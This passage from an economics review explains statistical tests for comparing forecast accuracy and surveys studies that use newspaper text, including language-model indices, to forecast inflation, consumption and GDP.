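| 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.36 | −0.32 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.220 | 0.1325 | 0.0875 | 0.2825 | 0.370 |

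The out-of-sample R-squared is 1 − 0.1325/0.220, or 0.40, which would be exceptionally high in a real study. The standard error of the average d is 0.167, so DM is 0.0875/0.167, or 0.52. Multiplying DM by the small-sample factor, √(3/4), lowers it to about 0.45. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a statistic at least this high about a third of the time.

In the Clark–West test, the average adjusted d is 0.370 and its standard error is 0.236, so the statistic is about 1.57. This is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

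These four observations only illustrate the arithmetic and are too few to support a conclusion. The whole gain comes from the third outcome, without which the news-based forecast would have about twice the benchmark's mean squared error. The second row shows how the adjustment works. The outcome was 0.2 below the benchmark forecast, but the news moved the forecast down by 0.5. This made the news-based forecast less accurate than the benchmark, yet after the adjustment the row counts in its favour.

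The results differ because the tests measure different things. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether one set of forecasts was more accurate than the other. The Clark–West test checks whether the extra predictors have any predictive content in the population, meaning that their coefficients would differ from zero if the researcher had unlimited data. In the example, the adjusted mean squared error of the news-based forecast is 0.1325 − 0.2825, or −0.15. An actual mean squared error cannot be negative, so the adjusted figure is not a measure of accuracy.

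Clark and West forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. With a fixed-length fitting window, adding an index of economic activity to an autoregression raised the mean squared error slightly, from 3.89 to 3.93. After an adjustment of about 1.0 to the larger model's error, the test statistic was 2.07, significant at the 5% level. The index very probably contained information about growth, but a forecaster choosing between the two fitted equations would still have done slightly better without it.

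Papers often print an out-of-sample R-squared with asterisks from a Clark–West test. The asterisks are only evidence that there would be some gain in accuracy if the coefficients were perfectly estimated, but readers can easily take them to mean that the actual gain is significant.

### Does the news-based forecast deserve any weight?

If the best weight on the news-based forecast in an average with an existing forecast is zero, economists say that the existing forecast encompasses it. To test this, they replace d with

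c = (benchmark error) × (benchmark error − news error)

and proceed as with Diebold–Mariano, including the small-sample correction. A significantly positive average is evidence that the news-based forecast deserves some weight.

The average of c is the benchmark's mean squared error minus the average product of the two errors. This is the numerator in the formula for the best combination weight in the previous section. A forecast can therefore pass this test while being less accurate than the benchmark.

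Because the benchmark error minus the news error equals n − b, c is half of Clark and West's adjusted d. The encompassing test and the Clark-West test are therefore the same calculation, as Clark and West point out. In the worked example the best weight on the news is 0.65, but that weight is chosen with hindsight, so it looks better than it would in practice. The encompassing test is most useful for comparing news with a forecast it does not nest, such as the Survey of Professional Forecasters. A researcher can also run the test in the other direction, to see whether the survey would improve the news-based forecast. If the test is significant in both directions, it is sensible to combine the two forecasts.

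### Testing methods instead of models

A central banker choosing a forecasting method for next year has to use estimated coefficients. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2006), Giacomini and White therefore test what they call the forecasting method, which includes the model, how the researcher estimates it and how much past data it uses. A correct model with too many coefficients can forecast worse than a simple model that is wrong.

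Their theory requires a fitting window of limited length, for example always the latest 120 months. The errors in the coefficients then never disappear, so the two forecasts do not become identical, and the test works for nested models. The theory also allows Bayesian and other estimation methods that the older theory excludes. In its basic form the statistic is the same as DM, but it now compares forecasting methods with their estimation errors included.

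The drawback is that the theory does not cover an expanding window, which Larsen and colleagues, among others, used. Clark and McCracken's simulations suggest that the difference between rolling and expanding windows is modest in practice.

Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test, for whether anything known today predicts which method will do better. A simple version is the regression

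d(t+h) = a + b × indicator(t) + error

where the indicator might be a measure of the business cycle or the latest known d. If a and b are both zero, the forecaster has no basis for preferring either method. If they are not, the forecaster can use the news-based method whenever the predicted d is positive.

McCracken (2020), in a paper also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, raises a strong objection to the conditional test. With squared errors, the hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy requires expected inflation to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts at every date. If this held for the forecasts of Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, it could not also hold for those of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, unless J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always made identical forecasts. The hypothesis is therefore almost certainly false, so a useful test should reject it often. In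 McCracken's simulations with 175 forecasts or fewer, the simpler version of the test rejected false hypotheses less than 30% of the time in most cases. At long horizons and in small samples, the version with an added indicator rejected true hypotheses up to 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, constructed a case in which the unconditional test's statistic grows without limit even though the hypothesis of equal accuracy is true. A limited fitting window alone therefore cannot guarantee a valid test, though one counterexample does not show that the problem is common in real data.

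### Gains that come and go

Suppose news lowers the average squared error by 0.50 in two crisis years and raises it by 0.02 in the other eighteen. Over the full twenty years the average gain is

(2 × 0.50 − 18 × 0.02) / 20 = 0.032

The news-based forecast has a lower average error, although it did slightly worse in 18 of the 20 years. Whether this counts as a success depends on how much the forecaster cares about crises, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell that there is a choice to make.

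Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010) is designed for such cases. The researcher computes a DM-type statistic over a moving window of, say, 60 consecutive forecasts and plots it over time. The null hypothesis is that the forecasts are equally accurate at every date, and the researcher rejects it if any value is large enough. The largest of many statistics will often exceed 1.96 by chance, so the cut-off is higher, at about 3 for a two-sided 5% test when each window covers 30% of the test period.

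The plot shows roughly when the advantage appeared and, unlike tests that split the sample by recession, does not require the researcher to specify dates in advance. But a five-year window averages an eighteen-month slump with the months around it, and a short window contains very little independent information about twelve-month forecasts. The researcher also has to choose the window's length, and that choice can change the result.

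Changing performance also affects the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the usual variance formula treats lasting shifts in the average d as noise. In the example above, the gap of 0.52 between crisis years and other years would inflate the standard error and make a real average gain harder to detect. They propose measuring the noise around a local average of d instead of the average for the whole period.

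This version tests only whether one forecast was better on average over the test period, and either forecast may have been better at particular times. It should be useful for news-based forecasts, though when twelve-month forecasts overlap, it may be hard to tell a lasting shift from a run of related errors.

### Where to split the sample

Every out-of-sample test needs a date at which fitting ends and testing begins. An earlier date gives more forecasts to test, but the first of them come from a model estimated less accurately on less data. With thirty years of data, a researcher who reserves the last ten for testing gets only ten twelve-month outcomes that don't overlap. Clark and McCracken found no theory of the best split, and the studies they cite range from one test observation for every twenty fitting observations to ten test observations for every fitting observation.

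Choosing the split after seeing the results is dangerous. Hansen and Timmermann report that searching for the most favourable split can raise the false-positive rate of a 5% test to over 20%. In a news study, starting the test period in 2007 rather than 2010 would include the financial crisis, so the choice could easily determine the main finding.

The best protection against a lucky result is to choose the start of the test period before seeing any forecast errors, and for a reason unrelated to them. For example, the test could start in the first year with enough articles. A second test period also helps. Using data from 1958 onwards, Clark and McCracken tested forecasts separately for 1977–1989 and 1990–2003 to see whether the performance lasted.

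### Many comparisons

A study with two news data sets, two algorithms and five horizons makes 20 comparisons with the benchmark. If news is useless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Real comparisons share outcomes and predictors, so their results tend to move together and the chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which here means requiring significance at 0.25%. This is safe but makes modest gains almost impossible to establish, particularly when the tests are closely related.

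Halbert White's "reality check", from 2000, accounts for the correlations. It resamples the d's of all the models together to estimate how good the best of the 20 would look if none were truly better than the benchmark. The actual best model has to exceed that standard. According to Clark and McCracken, a later version by Peter Hansen detects real gains more often and is weakened less by adding very poor models to the comparison. Both tests are meant for models that do not nest the benchmark. In separate work, Clark and McCracken developed a bootstrap for the case in which every model nests the benchmark, which is the usual situation when a researcher adds different sets of topics to one autoregression.

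The model confidence set, from Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), compares all the models with each other instead of with a fixed benchmark. It first tests whether they are equally accurate. If not, it drops the worst and tests again, stopping when the remaining models no longer differ significantly. In large samples, a 90% confidence set contains the best model at least 90% of the time. If news models and hard-data models both remain, we cannot tell from the data which is best. Many models often remain when the test period is short, so a news model's inclusion is only weak evidence that it forecasts well. Its removal is stronger evidence that it is less accurate than the best model.

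No correction can account for comparisons that researchers made but did not report. News studies offer many opportunities for unreported comparisons, because researchers can vary the newspapers, the number of topics and the treatment of tone before running any forecast.

### Diebold's objection

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015), one of the test's inventors, criticises the way economists had come to use it. He argues that there are simpler and more convincing ways to compare models, as opposed to forecasts, using the full sample. Examples are an ordinary test of whether the news coefficients are zero, and criteria that penalise extra coefficients, such as the Bayesian one in the previous section. Holding back a third of the data for testing wastes much of the information in it. Diebold also considers it largely false that out-of-sample tests protect particularly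 well against overfitting, though he thinks they are useful for learning how forecasts performed in particular historical episodes.

Inoue and Kilian made a related argument in 2004. According to Clark and McCracken's summary, they argued that out-of-sample tests are no more resistant to data mining than full-sample tests with appropriate cut-offs, and are less likely to detect real predictability.

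Hansen and Timmermann replied with a simulation that compares in-sample and out-of-sample tests at their usual cut-offs. They generated 50 observations and regressed them on useless predictors, four at a time. In sample, a single such model had a 5% chance of appearing significantly better than the benchmark. When they searched every set of four from 25 candidates, the chance that at least one would appear better rose above 70%. Out of sample, that chance reached 5% only when they searched 4,845 models, every set of four from 20 candidates. Useless predictors are less likely to succeed by luck out of sample because larger models start at a disadvantage there.

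But the Clark–West adjustment removes this disadvantage, as Hansen and Timmermann point out. A researcher who uses it gains power but loses much of the protection against data mining. The protection is also limited, because there are about 1.6 million ways to choose four topics from 80, and a researcher who picked topics by their test results could probably find an impressive set. A LASSO that chooses topics using only data from before each forecast date avoids this problem.

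Clark and McCracken think the best argument for out-of-sample tests is that they detect when a relation changes. A relation that held until 1995 and then vanished can look strong in a full-sample regression, but a series of forecasts will show it failing.

Diebold's objection is strongest against studies that claim only that news contains information about inflation. Even for these studies, the full-sample alternative is hard to apply, because there is no simple formula for the effective number of coefficients in a random forest, let alone in the topic model that produces its inputs. For a claim that news would have improved forecasts, there is no good substitute for making the forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both kinds of result, since a model that forecasts well out of sample but fits poorly in sample is more likely to have been lucky.

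### Which test fits which claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| These news-based forecasts were more accurate than those of a survey or a separate model | Diebold–Mariano with the small-sample correction | Enough forecasts that do not overlap |
| News contains information that the benchmark's own predictors lack | Clark–West, with a bootstrap at long horizons | The news model nests the benchmark, and least squares estimates both |
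| This way of using news forecasts better, estimation errors included | Giacomini–White, unconditional | A fitting window of limited length |
| A forecaster can tell in advance when news will help | Giacomini–White, conditional | An indicator chosen beforehand, and many forecasts |
| News would improve an existing forecast | Encompassing test | Weights that cannot be negative |
| The best of many news models beats the benchmark | Reality check, in the version for nested models if they nest it | The researcher includes every model tried |
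| Some models are clearly worse than the best | Model confidence set | The researcher includes every model tried |
| News helped at some times and not at others | Fluctuation test | A window length chosen beforehand |

Many news studies fit a LASSO or a random forest to an expanding sample. This does not meet the conditions of either the Clark–West or the Giacomini–White test. These studies can still use the Diebold–Mariano test if they take the forecasts as given, without any theory of how the models produced them. A significant result is then evidence about the accuracy of those forecasts in conditions like those of the test period, but it cannot establish that the topics have predictive content in the population.

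## Results for inflation

Most researchers who have tested news-based inflation forecasts in the United States, Britain and Canada report gains in accuracy. The gains range from very large to very small, and their size seems to depend more on the benchmark than on the newspaper or algorithm.

### Wall Street Journal topics and US inflation

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Economic Narratives*, fed topic series from the full text of the newspaper into machine-learning algorithms. Their forecasts were more accurate than the benchmarks and did better at long horizons than at short ones. The topics still added predictive information after the researchers controlled for a large set of hard macroeconomic indicators. Topics about inflation expectations and about the prices of specific goods contributed to the gain.

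The paper's abstract does not quantify these gains or name the benchmarks. It also does not state whether the researchers fitted the topics only to articles published before each forecast. If they used the whole archive, the true gains are probably smaller than the reported ones.

The long-horizon result is surprising, because getting information from newspapers before the official statistics come out helps little when forecasting a year ahead. An earlier abstract of the study, in Xiamen University's *Forecasting Inflation with Economic Narratives and Machine Learning* (2023), suggests that the news helps capture slow changes in the inflation rate that policymakers are aiming for. This is plausible because temporary price movements mostly fade over a long horizon, so a long-run forecast is largely an estimate of the trend. Articles about a central bank's resolve to control inflation could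 contain information about that trend before it shows up in prices.

A simpler possible explanation is that the benchmarks get worse as the horizon lengthens. The autoregression of Medeiros and colleagues, for example, was much less accurate than a random walk over twelve months. A news-based model tested against it would seem more useful at long horizons even if its own forecasts were mediocre. Comparing news-based forecasts with those from UC-SV, which also tracks a moving trend, would help to separate the two explanations.

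The match could also be due to chance, since US inflation drifted down for decades after 1980 and many topic shares drift too. The 2023 abstract reports gains in-sample and out-of-sample, which makes chance less likely, but a long-horizon test contains too few independent observations to rule it out.

The published abstract adds the claim about macroeconomic big data. An encompassing test, which checks whether the news-based forecast deserves any weight when combined with one based on hard data, could support this claim, but it wouldn't show how much accuracy a forecaster would have gained by using news. To measure that, the researchers would have to make forecasts with and without news and report both RMSEs.

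Some of the information in the useful topics may also be available directly from surveys. FRED-MD, the usual source of macroeconomic big data, includes an index of consumer sentiment but no survey of expected inflation. The *Wall Street Journal* regularly reports on such surveys, so a topic about inflation expectations could improve on FRED-MD partly because it reflects their results. Adding a survey of expected inflation to the benchmark would show whether the topic still improves the forecasts.

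FRED-MD has the price of oil and price indices for broad groups such as clothing and transport, but little detail below that. Boaretto and Medeiros found that a random forest using the separate components of the price index forecast Brazilian inflation very well. News topics about specific goods may therefore be a rough substitute for detailed price data. They could also add to such data, because journalists often report why a price is rising and how long the cause is likely to last.

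### Canadian newspapers against a random walk

For *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues (2026) collected over 50,000 articles on monetary policy published in major Canadian newspapers between 1977 and January 2024, and sorted the text into 20 topics. They then split each topic by whether its sentences concerned the past, the present, the future or none of these, and combined the split series with either tone or a measure of uncertainty. This produced 244 text predictors. They measured uncertainty by counting words such as "risk" and "unclear", which they found by starting with four terms and looking for others that newspapers use in similar contexts.

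The test runs from the start of 2003 to the third quarter of 2023. The researchers forecast CPI inflation one, two, four, six and eight quarters ahead, with each forecast covering inflation in that quarter alone. They used three penalised regressions, two kinds of tree-based model, two neural networks and three combinations of these. They estimated each model on a moving window of about 84 quarters, and each could use past inflation as well as the text series. Even with only three monthly values per series, a set of 80 text series gives 240 inputs, so the models relied heavily on penalties and other safeguards against overfitting.

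With topics split by tense and tone, the combination of all the models had an RMSE 38% below that of a random walk at two quarters and 31% below at six, but only 3% below at four. At four quarters, none of the ten models was significantly better than the random walk.

It is hard to think of an economic reason why news should be very useful for inflation in six months' time, useless for inflation in a year and useful again six months after that. The benchmark offers a simpler explanation. A random walk for a single quarter predicts that inflation in the future quarter will equal inflation in the latest one, so its error is the difference between the two. Suppose inflation fluctuates around a stable average with variance σ², and let ρ(h) be the correlation between inflation rates h quarters apart. Then

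mean squared error of the random walk = 2σ² × (1 − ρ(h))

A forecaster who predicts the average every time has a mean squared error of σ². The relative RMSE of this very lazy forecast is therefore

1 / √[2 × (1 − ρ(h))]

If ρ(h) is zero, the ratio is 0.71, so always predicting average inflation gives an error 29% lower than the random walk's, without using any newspaper text. If ρ(h) is 0.5, the two forecasts do equally well. Inflation in Canada stayed fairly close to its average for most of the test period, which favours predicting the average.

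Seasonal price changes can make ρ(h) alternate. Suppose prices rise by 1% every spring and don't change in autumn. In spring, a random walk forecasts 1% inflation for both the coming autumn and the next spring, so it is a full point too high for autumn and exactly right for spring. Statistics Canada does not seasonally adjust its headline CPI, and Ayivodji and colleagues describe their target only as the log difference of the CPI. If they used the headline index, the random walk would have been a poor benchmark at two and six quarters and a much better one at four and eight.

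The table gives their results for the set of predictors with topics, tense and tone. The last column, calculated from the formula above, shows the correlation at which a forecast of average inflation would have matched the combination of all the models.

| Quarters ahead | Relative RMSE, range over ten models | Relative RMSE, all models combined | Models significantly better at the 5% level | Correlation needed |
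|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74–0.93 | 0.78 | 9 of 10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.62 | 10 of 10 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.96–1.06 | 0.97 | none | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.69 | 10 of 10 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.88 | none | 0.35 |

The needed correlations fall, rise, fall and rise again, much as seasonal effects would make them. For GDP growth, which statisticians normally publish seasonally adjusted, the ratios stay between 0.64 and 0.77 at all five horizons. This is consistent with the seasonal explanation but doesn't prove it.

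If the explanation is right, the reliable results are those at four and eight quarters, where the random walk forecasts each quarter from the same season of an earlier year. Those results show at most a modest gain, and none of the 20 is significant. The explanation would also help explain the highly significant results at two and six quarters, because competing forecasts gain regularly against a benchmark that makes the same mistake every year, and the Diebold–Mariano test, which the researchers used, easily detects regular gains.

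Even apart from seasonality, the comparison with the random walk doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the models also use past inflation and flexible algorithms, while the random walk uses a single number. The researchers name an autoregression as a second benchmark but tabulate only the ratios to the random walk, and none of the predictor sets includes hard indicators. The best evidence that the text itself helped comes from comparing the predictor sets, since they all include the same past inflation. Splitting the topics by tense made little difference, but also adding tone or uncertainty gave larger gains.

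Later information may also have influenced the test results. Ayivodji and colleagues had six generative language models score the articles but kept the scores out of the forecasts, because the models' training text ran to 2023 or 2024. They measured tone with a fixed word list and FinBERT, which they consider largely safe. But FinBERT's financial training text runs to 2014, and that of the general model it builds on runs to October 2018, so the training text covers most of the test period. They also appear to have fitted a single topic model to the whole corpus.

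To measure each predictor's importance, the researchers computed SHAP values, which divide the gap between a model's prediction and average inflation among the inputs. For inflation two quarters ahead, series that combined a topic with uncertainty ranked high in every model they examined, but the topics varied. The random forest relied on the stock market and interest rates, the boosted trees on housing and price increases, and the neural network on the inflation target. These differences make the results hard to explain economically. The researchers also computed the values on the training data, so they show which inputs the fitted models used, which may not be the ones that made their later forecasts more accurate.

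### Expectations and the central bank's response

The Canadian study separately tests whether news affects households' inflation expectations. When the tone of coverage was one standard deviation more positive, households expected inflation a year ahead to be 0.20 percentage points higher than predicted from their previous expectations. For inflation five years ahead, the estimate was smaller and not significant. The paper's theoretical model assumes that the press treats a strong economy as good news even when inflation is rising with it, which would explain why more positive coverage goes with higher expected inflation. But the data cover only 36 quarters, from late 2014 to 2023, and the inflation surge of 2021–2022 probably dominates them.

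Central bankers also read newspapers, which makes the forecasting results harder to interpret. Ayivodji and colleagues estimate that between 1991 and 2019, the Bank of Canada set its interest rate 0.27 to 0.46 percentage points higher when newspaper tone was one standard deviation more positive, holding the bank's own forecasts constant. Changes in interest rates take a year or more to have most of their effect on prices. If newspapers warned of inflation and the bank raised rates in time to prevent it, the warning would look like a false alarm in the data.

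The weak results at four and eight quarters therefore count less against news as a predictor of inflation than they seem to. But the same defense applies to every indicator that a central bank watches, and a private forecaster who needs to know next year's inflation gains nothing from a warning of a change that policy will offset.

### Counts of headlines and words

Counting headlines takes much less work than fitting a topic model. In *The demand and supply of information about inflation*, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2022) measured the supply of information by counting *Wall Street Journal* articles with "inflat" in the title, and demand by Google searches for terms such as "inflation rate". They conclude that both matter for how inflation develops.

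This result is compatible with the work of Larsen and colleagues, though their LASSO dropped a count of inflation words when it chose predictors of households' expectations. An article usually has inflation in its title only if inflation is the main subject, so a headline count should contain less noise than a count over the full text. Larsen and colleagues were also explaining what households expected, and the LASSO might have dropped a useful count because several topics together carried the same information.

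Search data need particular caution. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Inflation Narratives and Their Consequences* reports a correlation of 0.77 between Google searches for "inflation" from June 2018 to June 2023 and the inflation that households expected in the Michigan survey. Both series were fairly stable until 2021 and then rose together, so much of the correlation probably comes from a single episode. It doesn't show that searches would have given an early warning or would be useful in an ordinary year.

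A simple count also goes up whether journalists report that inflation is rising or falling. In separate work, Ayivodji uses a language model and word lists to determine the direction, then subtracts the number of articles or tweets about deflation from the number about inflation. This gives a daily measure of expectations, which a forecaster could use between the monthly surveys if it reflects what people expect and not only the latest CPI report.

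In Britain, Kalamara and colleagues used a machine learning algorithm to determine which words matter. In the 2022 version of their paper, they conclude that newspaper text materially improves forecasts of inflation, GDP and unemployment, and that their method outperforms older text measures, especially in periods of stress.

### Indices from language models

*Parsing the pulse*, by Smets and others (2025) at the Bank for International Settlements, uses a large language model to turn press reports into indices of growth and inflation. It then splits the indices into parts due to demand, supply and deeper structural forces. A central banker might find this split more useful than a slightly better forecast, because the right response to inflation depends on its cause.

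The indices track the official data closely, and adding them improved the out-of-sample forecasts of simple statistical models. Smets and his co-authors take the improvement as a sign that the press contains information missing from traditional data. Simple models are too weak a benchmark to show this, because an index could improve their forecasts just by reflecting oil prices or wages.

An index that matched current inflation perfectly would add nothing to a model that already included current inflation. Only the part of the index that differs from the official figures can improve the forecast, and that part may be information or noise. This limitation also applies to the ECB's keyword index, which has a correlation of 0.85 with inflation.

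Look-ahead bias is another concern, because a language model's training text may describe how the surge of 2021–2023 turned out. Ayivodji and colleagues call this problem unambiguous for forecasting tests. If they are right, tests on months before a model's training cut-off may be too favourable to its index. Comparing the model's scores with those of other language models does little to rule out this bias. In the Canadian study, the scores of the six generative models often had correlations above 0.7 with one another and agreed much less with the word list's scores. Some of this agreement must come from reading sentences better than a word list can, but all six models were also trained on the same history, so they could share the same look-ahead bias.

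### A harder benchmark

Only a few of these studies compare news-based forecasts with one that an institution uses. *Enhancing Inflation Nowcasting with LLM* (2024) does so for the current month, using the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily estimate of inflation as the benchmark. That estimate comes from a simple model based mainly on past inflation and on oil and petrol prices. The model is hard to beat because petrol accounts for much of the month-to-month movement in US inflation, and its price is known well before the CPI report.

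The researchers trained a language model on financial news to recognise sentiment about inflation and used it to build a monthly index called NEWS. Adding the index to the Cleveland model improved its forecasts marginally in tests on 2020–2023, when inflation was unusually volatile.

This was probably a fair test of whether news helps forecast inflation in the current month, and the result weakens the argument that newspapers help because they are available early. Petrol prices were available just as early and were more precise. However, a test of at most 48 months could miss a small but real gain. The result also has little bearing on forecasts for the following year, for which current petrol prices are much less useful.

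### How the benchmark changes the answer

The table shows the main results. The figures from Larsen and colleagues are especially useful because they compare one set of news-based forecasts with two benchmarks.

| Study | Text | Benchmark | Horizon | Result for the news | Surge of 2021–2023 in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | US, Dow Jones topics | Past inflation only | One period | Relative RMSE 0.63 | No |
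| Larsen and colleagues | US, Dow Jones topics | FRED-MD, same method | One period | Relative RMSE 0.92 | No |
| Hong and colleagues | US, *Wall Street Journal* topics | Standard models | Short and long | More accurate, especially at long horizons | At most partly in the 2022 draft |
| Ayivodji and colleagues | Canada, topics with tense and tone | Random walk | 1–8 quarters | Relative RMSE 0.62–0.97 | Yes |
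| *Parsing the pulse* | US, language-model indices | Simple statistical models | Not stated in the abstract | More accurate | Not stated in the abstract |
| *Enhancing Inflation Nowcasting with LLM* | US, sentiment about inflation | Cleveland Fed's estimate | Current month | Marginally more accurate | Yes |

The reduction in RMSE that Larsen and colleagues report falls from 37% to 8% when FRED-MD replaces the weak benchmark, even though the newspapers and topics are the same. The gain over the Cleveland Fed's estimate is also small, although the horizon and the text measure are different. A forecaster who already has good hard data can therefore expect a gain of a few percent from news, or possibly none.

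Hong and colleagues found that news adds predictive power to macroeconomic big data, which is the main reason to hope for more from text. The finding would be much more persuasive with a relative RMSE, ideally for a random forest on hard data with and without the news topics, because Medeiros and colleagues found that a random forest could cut the error at twelve months without any text.

The studies disagree about the horizon at which news helps most. Hong and colleagues found it more useful in the long run, while the Canadian gains were largest at two and six quarters and weak at four and eight. The targets may not be comparable, because the Canadian models predict a single quarter, and the likely seasonal pattern makes it hard to tell how the usefulness of news changes with the horizon. The evidence for a long-run advantage therefore comes mostly from one American study. Such an advantage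 is at least consistent with the weak result for the current month, for which forecasters have better sources than newspapers.

### Did the surge help or hurt?

A test that ends before 2021 covers decades of mostly low inflation, and the result of one that includes the surge can depend heavily on it. For example, a hypothetical test might cover 83 quarters, as the Canadian one does. In 75 of them, the news-based forecast and the benchmark both have typical errors of 0.5 percentage points. In the other eight, the typical error is 1.5 points for the news-based forecast and 2.0 for the benchmark. The relative RMSE over the whole test is then about 0.85, although the news-based forecast was no more accurate than the benchmark in about 90% of the quarters.

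The surge could also have hurt the news-based forecasts in Canada. With a moving window of about 84 quarters, a forecast made in 2021 used data from roughly 2000 onwards, when Canadian inflation was low and stable. The models therefore had hardly any examples of high inflation to learn from, whereas the random walk forecasts didn't depend on such examples and rose with inflation after a delay. The news-based models may well have beaten the random walk before 2021 and lost to it for part of the surge. Ayivodji and colleagues report only one figure per model and horizon for the whole test, so the two periods can't be separated.

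The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites a July 2022 draft by Hong and colleagues on the American topics. US inflation had only just peaked then, so the draft could cover at most the rise in inflation, and the published results leave out the fall unless the researchers later extended their data. Adämmer and colleagues compared text with economic indicators as predictors of, among other things, the risk of unusually high or low inflation. Their data end in December 2021 and include only the beginning of the rise.

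A news-based model would need to be tested on both the rise and the fall in inflation, with the same settings throughout, before anyone could say that it forecasts well during a surge. Newspapers were still full of inflation stories in late 2022, when the rate had begun to fall, so the forecasts of a model that associated heavy coverage with rising prices would have stayed too high. Professional forecasters missed the rise but predicted the fall very well.

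## Results for output, consumption and employment

Many of the inflation studies compared news with a weak benchmark or changed the data and the algorithm at the same time. Ellingsen and colleagues ran a cleaner test for US output. They forecast growth in GDP, consumer spending and business investment with three algorithms (the LASSO, a random forest and principal components), giving each one either 80 Dow Jones topics, frozen after 1995, or real-time vintages of FRED-MD.

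### News against hard data

The test ran from the first quarter of 1996 to the first quarter of 2020. At the end of each month, every model forecast growth in the current quarter and each of the next two, giving nine comparisons per variable. The table shows the RMSE of the best news-based model divided by that of the best hard-data model. The ratios are calculated from the errors that Ellingsen and colleagues reported for both models relative to the same autoregression, so rounding could change the last digit.

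| Quarter forecast | Forecast made at the end of | Consumption | Investment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Month 1 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Current | Month 2 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| Current | Month 3 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Next | Month 1 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Next | Month 2 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Next | Month 3 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| After next | Month 1 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
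| After next | Month 2 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| After next | Month 3 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

The news-based forecasts were more accurate than those from hard data in seven of the nine comparisons for consumption, and most of these differences were significant at the 10% level in a Diebold–Mariano test. The largest gain was about 8%, the same as Larsen and colleagues found for inflation when they compared news with FRED-MD. Forecasts from hard data were more accurate in every comparison for investment, and none of the differences for GDP were significant.

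The news-based and hard-data forecasts of GDP growth were about equally accurate, but neither improved much on an autoregression, which uses only past GDP growth. The RMSE of the news-based forecasts was 0.93 to 1.00 times that of the autoregression, and none of the gains was significant. The hard-data forecasts had ratios of 0.90 to 1.02, with one significant gain. For consumption, the news-based ratios were between 0.86 and 0.94, and all nine gains were significant at the 5% level. Unlike the autoregression, the news models did not use past consumption growth.

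Ellingsen and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a constant growth rate, and the results show why a large gain can still be insignificant. For consumption forecasts made in the third month of a quarter, the news model's RMSE was only 0.46 to 0.49 times the benchmark's, but none of these gains was significant. For forecasts of the current quarter made in the second month, a ratio of 0.85 was significant at the 1% level. The news model's errors hardly changed between the two months, so the benchmark's RMSE must have nearly doubled, probably because of a few very large misses.

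The advantage of news depended heavily on which quarter the models were forecasting. At the end of a quarter's third month, models using hard data forecast that quarter's consumption much better than models using news, but models using news forecast the next quarter's better. This reversal is more likely to come from the monthly consumer spending figure in FRED-MD than from the crude way the researchers filled in missing figures, because both forecasts used the same data on the same day. By the end of a quarter, forecasters already know spending in two of its three months, which helps a great deal with forecasting that quarter and much less with the next. When the LASSO used hard data, its error for current-quarter consumption fell by roughly 20% between the first month and the third.

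Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that news is more forward-looking. The table only partly supports this, because the advantage in forecasting consumption shrinks to 2–4% two quarters ahead.

Picking the best model after the fact makes both the news-based models and the others look more accurate than they would have been in real time, so the researchers also combined all six forecasts using weights estimated in real time. For forecasts made in the first month of a quarter, the news-based models received more than 70% of the weight for consumption and more than 50% for GDP during most of 2002–2020. Three of the six forecasts used news, so equal weights would also have given news 50%. The GDP result is therefore weak evidence, while the consumption result is fairly strong. News even received over 20% of the weight for investment in the next two quarters, although the weights could not be negative.

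All these results come from comparing the forecasts with revised data. The main conclusions also held for the first and second releases, but the news-based forecasts did relatively better against the final figures.

### Topics that matter briefly

The random forest was usually the best algorithm for news, and the choice of algorithm mattered more with news than with hard data. This may be because topic series have many sudden spikes. A regression tree can treat a spike as a yes-or-no question, such as whether coverage of health care is unusually high, whereas in a linear model a spike twice as large has to change the forecast twice as much.

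When the LASSO could choose from both data sets, it selected only about 5% of the news predictors on average and rarely kept them for long. In the consumption forecasts, the chance that it would keep a selected news predictor for 15 consecutive quarters was about 1%, and more than three times as high for a hard indicator. Ellingsen and colleagues explain this by arguing that industrial production always measures the same thing, while a topic's significance depends on the day's news. But the LASSO would also drop predictors quickly if it had selected them by chance and they failed to hold up in new data. The gains for consumption suggest that not all the selections were accidental, but the turnover alone doesn't show which ones were.

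The researchers also checked whether news topics or hard indicators tend to move first. On average, past values of a topic helped to predict almost 40% of the hard indicators, whereas no hard indicator helped to predict as many as 20% of the topics. This fits the idea that journalists pick up developments before statisticians do. However, the topic series are much noisier and therefore harder to predict, which biases the comparison in favour of news.

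Accounting for the tone of the news did not improve the forecasts. For consumption, forecasts from topic shares alone had an RMSE 4% to 11% lower than those from tone alone, and 2% to 7% lower than those from shares multiplied by tone. For investment and GDP, tone made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that their method of scoring tone was too simple.

### Why consumption and not investment?

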